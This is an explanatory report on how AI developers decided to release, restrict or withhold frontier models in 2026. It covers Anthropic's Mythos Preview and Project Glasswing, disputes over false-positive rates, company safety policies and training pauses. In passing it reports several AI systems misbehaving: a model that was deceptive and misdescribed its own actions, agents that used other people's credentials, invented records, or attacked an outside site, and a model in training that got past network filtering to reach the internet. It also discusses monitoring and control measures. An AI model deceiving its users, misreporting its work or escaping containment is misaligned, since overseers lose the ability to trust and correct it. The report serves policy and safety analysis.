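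Anthropic restricted access at its own discretion, saying in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it had judged catastrophic risk to be low. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model, though with substantial uncertainty.

The decision also wasn't due to an inability to measure the model, because Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview carry out the dangerous task. Better elicitation could only have strengthened that evidence. For AI research, however, the tests could no longer show that the model fell short, so Anthropic relied on judgement, concluded that it did, and kept using it. The case is therefore a poor precedent for withholding a model on the grounds that nobody can tell how capable it is.

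Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Williams, 2026) lists more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because a defender testing a flaw may have to write the same code as an attacker.

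Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It expected many rivals to have models of similar ability within six to 12 months. It also said that it had not developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no one else had either. Anthropic made its decision about Mythos Preview's successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a week later.

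### The dispute over false alarms

When it launched the programme, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and browser. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noted that the company did not give a false-positive rate or a comparison with existing automated tools. She added that withholding the model from the public served Anthropic's image and made it harder for independent experts to check the claims.

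False positives matter because someone has to examine every report. A model that reports a hundred real flaws and nothing else is far more useful, and far more dangerous, than one that reports the same flaws among thousands of mistakes. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, security expert Bruce Schneier and co-author David Lie compared the launch to a highlight reel. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but outsiders did not know how representative those reports were. Tom's Hardware objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws was an extrapolation from the same 198.

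Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, indicates how often the model's findings were false positives. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

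A false-positive rate of about 9% is low enough to make the reports useful, but the model overrates the severity of many of its findings. If 62.4% holds for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws it rated severe would be severe, which still supports the claim of thousands. The 198 reports from April showed little sign of this overrating. The update doesn't establish that the 1,752 were a random sample, and a favourable selection would make the model look more accurate than it is on both measures.

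About five months into the programme, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities.

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 |
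| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| In the ledger but not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicates | 2 |
| Not yet in the ledger | 23,417 |

Garrity doubted Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4% of the findings were real, because more had been withdrawn than fixed. These counts aren't enough to tell whether the claim is right. The withdrawn findings make up 9% of the ledger, about what we would expect if 91% were real. But most of the other reports were still open, and some of those will probably turn out to be wrong. Some withdrawals may also come from reports that Anthropic sent without checking because maintainers had asked for them. There were already 1,129 such reports in May.

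Garrity has stronger evidence on severity. Among findings with both ratings, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, while its ledger listed 202.

### Was Mythos Preview better than existing tools?

Khlaaf's other question is harder to answer. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* points out that the Firefox attack required common security features to be switched off and built on flaws that Opus had already found. The system card confirms both points. Newport also cites the head of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, who reported that small, cheap models with public weights recovered much of the analysis when given the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out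 is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

The curl project offers a fairer comparison. Its software, which transfers data over networks, is among the most thoroughly checked in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Of the five flaws Mythos Preview reported, one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. By contrast, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic.

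Epoch AI tried to reconcile this evidence by separating finding flaws from exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. For exploit development, the researchers combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The 90% interval runs from three to 13 months, so the model was almost certainly ahead. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

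No unsaturated benchmark was available for finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 3.6 times the 2025 level in May, but Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on running them. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's practical advantage came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. Its skill at exploiting flaws helps, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. According to Garrity's figures, its judgement of severity still fell well short of the maintainers'.

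Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that the model's ability to build complete attacks worried the company most and was a primary reason for the restricted release. The critics' best evidence is about finding flaws, which Anthropic's publicity had focused on, so it does little to weaken the case for restricting access.

Another objection is that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that companies already have many known flaws that they don't fix, and that over 99% of those Mythos Preview had found were unpatched at launch. Anthropic largely conceded this in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The low number was partly due to timing, since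 a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average and the standard 90-day disclosure period was still running. If Lindner is right, defenders gain less from the programme, but a general release also looks riskier, because attackers don't have to wait for a patch.

In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complained that Anthropic was still asking people to trust it. Anthropic had already explained that details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. This justifies secrecy about individual flaws, but not about totals and error rates. Schneier and Lie had asked for those figures in April, along with independent audits and funded access for academic researchers. They considered Anthropic's restraint a sign of seriousness but objected that a single company was deciding whose software to defend first.

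## How developers decide to release, restrict or withhold a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have written policies on dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically commit to halting deployment, and in some circumstances development, if a worrying capability appears before they have safeguards for it. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview at its own discretion.

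### From a feared harm to a decision

A developer begins with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI model to cause harm and how. For example, someone with a degree in biology might use its advice to make a known biological weapon. The developer then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the model would make this a serious risk. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets this threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

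The developer then gathers evidence of what the model can do, such as benchmark scores and the results of red-teaming and uplift trials. If the model may be over the threshold, the developer needs safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and measures to prevent theft of the model's weights. Finally, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. If they are, the developer can still sell a model that is over the threshold.

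The possible decisions range from general release to stopping work on a model:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| General release with extra safeguards | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
| General release without some functions | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Access for selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Use inside the company only | Anthropic's "Model 2", as of August 2026 |
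| Pause in internal use | An OpenAI model for long-running tasks, reported in July 2026 |
| Cancelled release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
| Pause or delay in training | OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026; Anthropic's next model, November 2026 |

Model 2 is one of two successors to Mythos 5 that Anthropic disclosed in August, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Staff were already using it heavily to write software. It may not have been ready for release, so the table lists its status at the time, which doesn't necessarily reflect a decision to withhold it.

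### The three policies

| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determinations | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
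| What triggers action | Thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in sensitive roles, and automated research | A "High" or "Critical" rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, among others |
| Internal deployment | Covered, mainly through published risk reports | Covered by a duty to have safeguards during development once a model is Critical | Covered for large-scale use of models that reach the levels for AI research |

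In all three cases the company judges its own model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but leadership can reject its recommendations. Anthropic has given some power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint members of the company's board. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has agreed to let outside evaluators assess and report on its work, though it still makes the release decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR and three other organisations will get "deep access" to its models, data and staff. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

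Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies differ most clearly on hacking. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, which fits its statement that the policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. OpenAI has rated models for cyber ability all along, so a similar model would trigger a formal process at OpenAI.

Anthropic's policy also became less binding with version 3, in February 2026. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If the company could not put them in place at once, it had to reduce the risk in the meantime. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could automate research, for instance, Anthropic recommends that developers make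 a strong argument that not even hackers backed by leading states could use the model or its stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan at that threshold is to complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish its findings. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. OpenAI's framework has a similar but narrower clause, quoted by AiNews, that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

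Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, criticizes Anthropic for giving up its commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out Calvin's complaints and the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who listed costly choices the company had made for safety, including the delay of Mythos. Anthropic also made clear in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. That freedom is harder to enforce than a promise, because outsiders could not accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment if it chose not to pause.

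### How the policies reach models used only inside the company

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies, for now, mostly to models used inside AI companies. It covers systems that staff rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model that helps to train its successor could fit this description even if it is never released.

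Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is the only one mainly about ability. The others concern what the models tend to do, whether the company would stop them, and whether it has thought of the right dangers. Anthropic considers severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe from such misalignment. The report lists several limitations, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that they may recognise tests more often.

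OpenAI and Anthropic have separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Calvin objects that Anthropic's compliance document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's coverage of internal models depends largely on its voluntary policy.

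### When tests cannot exclude a threshold

Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer that cannot show that a model is below a threshold may treat the model as if it were above. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained this rule, and it has shaped several of OpenAI's releases since 2025.

The reasoning behind the rule is a comparison of costs. Let $q$ be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, $H$ the expected harm if it has and the developer adds no safeguards, and $C$ the cost of safeguards that would prevent the harm. Adding them is worthwhile if

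$$qH > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{C}{H}.$$

If the harm would be 100 times as costly as the safeguards, the developer should add them whenever $q$ is above 1%.

Saturation makes it hard to get below such a figure. Suppose that a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that its model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would succeed at a certain test 95% of the time. The value of the result then depends on how often harmless models succeed at the same test:

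| Test | Harmless models that succeed | $q$ if the model succeeds | $q$ if the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched to the threshold | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Saturated | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |

Only a failure on the well-matched test brings the probability below 1%. With the saturated test, the developer should add safeguards whatever the result, so the test can't affect its decision. The numbers are made up, and nobody can estimate $H$ with any precision, but the same is true for any harm that is large compared with the cost of the safeguards.

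OpenAI applied the rule to biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it treated the model as High anyway, added safeguards and put it on general sale. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

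In both cases the precautionary rule led OpenAI to add safeguards but did not stop it from releasing the model. A High rating restricts deployment only until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and by the time of each release it had classifiers and monitoring that it considered adequate.

The rule disrupted OpenAI's work more when the company applied it to the Critical level. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at this level, even if it does not plan to release the model. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra might have reached Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.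 This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored work requires. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. A significant number of Astra workloads stopped until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems.

On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, less than seven months after it had first treated a model as High. The framework has no level above Critical, so its ratings, like scores on a saturated benchmark, can no longer separate Astra from a successor that is much better at hacking.

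eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI considered its framework outdated and was already rewriting it.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. Its policy at the time required a written case for any model that crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The case had to identify the most pressing risks from misalignment and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it found that crossing was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In doing so, it did much of what the policy would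 have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

This worked because the main requirement was a document. A developer can readily assume that its model has crossed a threshold when that only requires a report or a better classifier. If crossing the threshold would stop a training run, the company has a strong motive to find that its model is below it.

### Caution, capability and conduct

In February 2019, before any of these policies existed, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no threshold and no test of how much the model would help a propagandist. It held the full model back out of general caution, so GPT-2's harmless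 release is weak evidence that it would be safe to release a model that has already shown a dangerous ability in tests.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber abilities. Customers could still use it for programming, mathematics or office work. According to OpenAI's *Safety* page, the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product for cybersecurity work, on 5 November.

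OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but news broke on 28 September that it had cancelled the release. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as "model laziness", but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work.

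A developer's options depend on why it is restricting a model. If the model is too good at hacking, the developer can choose who uses it, as both companies did by giving defenders access that the public did not have. This helps much less if the model itself exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, because even a careful, honest user may not be able to tell and can still suffer the damage. OpenAI chose to work on making later models safer instead of releasing this one.

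Evidence about conduct is also harder to interpret than evidence about ability, because a model that behaves well once may not always do so, whereas one success is enough to show that it can do a task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence. Fixed tests check for known faults, such as getting around an explicit prohibition or hiding an obstacle from the user. Monitoring of training and internal work can reveal faults that no test was designed to find. OpenAI also gives other AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for situations in which the model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

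Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and rare faults may take a long time to appear. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The usual fear is the opposite, that a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. But models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. If this holds generally, tests of conduct are better at comparing two models than at predicting how often either will misbehave. They would best support a finding such as that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor.

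Internal use can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks had revealed new kinds of failure. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This evidence came after the decision to deploy the model internally, rather than before it.

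### Stopping or delaying training

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It wanted time to secure its research systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and after the preliminary finding about Astra. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller-scale training and tests to check how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's explanation that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

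A second pause followed a month later, after a model in training had reached the live internet through a gap in OpenAI's network filtering. The news report *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The safety case relied on the network controls where the gap was found, so OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Before resuming, it required confirmation that the gap was closed and further attacks on the system by its own testers. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

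The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to the news site Infobae. OpenAI stopped work because an assumption about its safeguards had failed, and it didn't need a new measurement of what the model could do. A developer that writes its argument down and lists its assumptions can notice when one of them turns out to be false, a warning it would not get by relying on a low test score.

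On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without such a document. The company called full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration. It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

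OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out requirements for three stages in a model's life, with a safety review before the model moves to the next:

- During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxed environments.
- Before and during internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely.
- For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and against misalignment at scale.

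IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, gives some details. Training environments for frontier models no longer have access to the live internet, and several layers of isolation separate them from other systems. Once a model is in internal use, staff can connect it to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its infrastructure. Containment then offers less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, on blocking harmful actions and on real-time monitoring. A system called Control Room can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

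OpenAI expects the requirement for stronger evidence of alignment to slow its releases. The requirements also make internal deployment a separate stage with its own tests, whereas the 2025 framework tied duties before release mainly to the Critical level. OpenAI wrote these rules and applies them itself.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

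*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in general release. The more detailed accounts show that Anthropic postponed training, which will presumably delay the eventual product but does not withdraw any existing model.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27% in six weeks. The delay also tests Anthropic's revised policy. The company held back a model though no rule required it to, as it had with Mythos Preview, but it alone will decide whether the January standard has been met.

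### The government's part

The US government tests some models before release under a voluntary framework, most of which is secret. On 4 August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish the updated version. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Homeland Security Newswire). He says the public will not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the testers use, which "trusted partners" get early access, or how the government reaches its conclusions.

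Londoño accepts that some details must stay secret because they could help attackers, but he argues that the government could still publish its definitions and criteria. His main point is that outside testing is supposed to let people trust a developer's claims without taking the developer's word for them. If the tests are secret, people have to take the government's word as well. A company that fails could suspect political motives, and others could suspect favouritism when a company passes.

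The administration has also restricted models itself. Londoño cites its export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a case in which it deemed a model unsafe for release. Export controls are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or people, so they don't depend on the developer's policy or consent. They may protect the public when a developer has misjudged its model. But without published criteria, outsiders can't check whether the government judged the model better than the developer did.

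Both companies now want rules that would also bind their rivals. Amodei proposes that developers assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release. Anthropic objects to stopping alone because a careful developer would fall behind, and rules that bind every developer would address that objection.

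OpenAI proposes shared capability thresholds, with each developer showing that its safeguards are adequate before it crosses the next one. The first requirement would be that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity the closest thing to an IQ score for a model, to be combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens before seeing it, then

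$$\text{perplexity} = e^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i}.$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity requires no answer key and no experts to write harder questions, which avoids some of the problems that make benchmarks less useful over time. But a perplexity threshold would not directly measure whether a model can break into a network or help to make a weapon. Scaffolds and additional computing can also make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Regulators would still need to test for dangerous abilities, despite the problems such tests have when models score near the maximum.

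## Arguments for and against keeping a more capable model internal

The simplest argument for withholding a model is that nobody can show it is harmless. Whether that justifies withholding it depends on how informative the tests are and how valuable a release would be.

### Uncertainty in numbers

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It runs a good rule-out test, which dangerous models fail 10% of the time and harmless ones 70%. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to

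$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.02}{0.58} \approx 3.4\%.$$

On a saturated test, dangerous models might succeed 99% of the time and harmless ones 97%. If a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, a success would leave that chance at about 20%. A failure would lower it to 7.7%, but only about one model in 40 would fail.

Let $q$ be the chance that the model is dangerous, $H$ the harm its release would cause if it is dangerous, and $B$ the benefit of release. The expected harm outweighs the benefit when $qH > B$, which means $H$ is more than $1/q$ times $B$.

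| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous | Withhold if the harm would exceed the benefit by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 5 |
| Fails the good test | 3.4% | 29 |
| Succeeds at the good test | 43% | 2.3 |
| Succeeds at the saturated test | 20.3% | 4.9 |

If the harm would be ten times the benefit, the developer should release a model that fails the good test and withhold one that succeeds. After a success on the saturated test, the developer should keep withholding the model, because the result gives it no reason to change its decision.

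The decision under uncertainty also depends on how large the harm would be relative to the benefit. The same 20% chance of danger favours release if the harm would be only three times the benefit. If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, the developer would have to get the chance of danger below 0.1% to justify release. Even for a model that failed the good test, the chance would be far higher than that, so the argument would rule out almost every new model.

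The 20% is also a guess. A developer that started with an estimate of 5% would still be at about 5% after the saturated test, so colleagues who disagreed before the test will disagree just as much afterwards. A delay helps only if somebody uses it to build a better test, strengthen the safeguards or repair the software that the model could attack.

### Three positions

So far the choice has been between an unprotected release and no release, but developers and their critics argue about three other options.

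| Position | What has to be true for it to work | Main danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Release with safeguards | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring stop most misuse, and the model stays within its instructions | Users get around the safeguards |
| Keep the model internal | The company can contain and supervise the model | The model escapes or sabotages research, or somebody steals or misuses it |
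| Stop training more capable models | Rivals stop too, or stopping alone is still worth the cost | Existing models, and rivals that carry on |

Suppose again that $q$ is 20% and the harm is ten times the benefit, so an unprotected release has an expected harm of $2B$. Safeguards that prevent 80% of the harm reduce this to $0.4B$. If internal use carries a tenth of the risk of an unprotected release, its expected harm is $0.2B$. Keeping the model internal would then avoid $0.2B$ of harm but give up a benefit of $B$, so the developer should release it with safeguards. If the safeguards prevented only 20% of the harm, keeping the model internal would avoid $1.4B$ of harm, which is more than the lost benefit, and would be the better choice. This comparison leaves out the developer's own gains from using the model internally.

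### A head start for defenders

Withholding a model can give defenders time to prepare. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a draft announcement of Anthropic's plan to give organisations early access to a new model so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. The company later did this through Project Glasswing.

Rivals limit how long the head start lasts. The day after Anthropic announced the restriction, Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for a small group of companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public.

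Others will soon have the same ability, which shortens the benefit of withholding a model but is also why defenders need a head start. If they repair a flaw in the second month, an attacker who gets a comparable model in the sixth can't exploit it. But repairs have to keep up with discoveries, and in the first months of Project Glasswing they did not. The argument is also weaker for biology, because developing and distributing protection against a new pathogen takes much longer than repairing a program.

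Defenders without access to a withheld model don't get the preparation time that those with access do. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

### Releases that cannot be undone, and benefits that users lose

A developer can release a withheld model later, but it can withdraw a released model only if it has kept the weights private. OpenAI did this in 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* notes that OpenAI's tests had failed to catch the problem. Withdrawing a model does not undo attacks already carried out with it, so the difficulty of reversing a release is still some reason to withhold a model, even if its weights would stay private.

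One argument against keeping a more capable model internal is that users lose whatever it would have done for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who shares that expectation has to consider the people who would die because of a delay. Amodei still argues for slower progress because he thinks work on preventing the risks needs time to catch up.

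The public can get some benefits from a model without its release. With help from a research version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open for more than 150 years. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities around the Lean proof language said they had formally verified it. People can check a proof without access to the model that helped produce it, but most of the value of a release would come from letting them use the model on their own problems.

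Releasing a model with safeguards has a drawback for users too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that the model's cautious settings might block some legitimate security work.

If another company releases an equally dangerous model after six months, withholding a model prevents at most six months of harm and deprives users of at most six months of benefit, so the ratio between harm and benefit stays roughly the same. The prospect that rivals will catch up is therefore a weaker objection to withholding than it first appears, unless the company that waits permanently loses customers or influence over how others behave.

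### Suspicions about the motive

When a developer withholds a model, it asks the public to believe in a danger that only the developer and its chosen partners have measured. Some people suspect that the developer wants publicity. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says that in 2019 some researchers thought OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was wise, while others dismissed it. It argues that Mythos Preview came with much better evidence of danger than GPT-2 did.

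A company might also withhold a model because it lacks computing power. The newsletter Universe of AI describes an internal memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of relying on "fear, restriction" and of failing to secure enough computing power. A company with such a shortage could not serve a large model to everyone and might prefer to present the limit as a precaution. But the memo came from a competitor, and the newsletter gives no evidence that a shortage drove any release decision. A shortage would also explain high prices or a waiting list better than it explains Anthropic's rule that partners could use the model only for cybersecurity.

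Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* applies the same suspicion to the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November. Nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or will see when training begins. In October, Anthropic had listed the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. After the listing, it presented the delay to the public as responsible conduct. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

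There is also evidence that these decisions cost money. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September to warn about AI, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He said that executives express more fear in private than in public, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The share price evidence is inconclusive. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price on 24 November, the day of a widely read report about the dangers of its unreleased models. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that they rose more than 10% on the day the delay made headlines, after falling the week before.

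A company can profit from a true warning, so its motive is weak evidence of whether the model is dangerous. To judge the danger, outsiders need error rates, test results and independent evaluators. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained to Transformer in 2025 that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

### Harm from models that were never released

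Keeping a model internal protects people from misuse by outsiders, but not from the model's own behaviour or from the company's staff. This is the most serious objection to withholding a model. It was a prediction until July 2026, when OpenAI made two disclosures about actual events.

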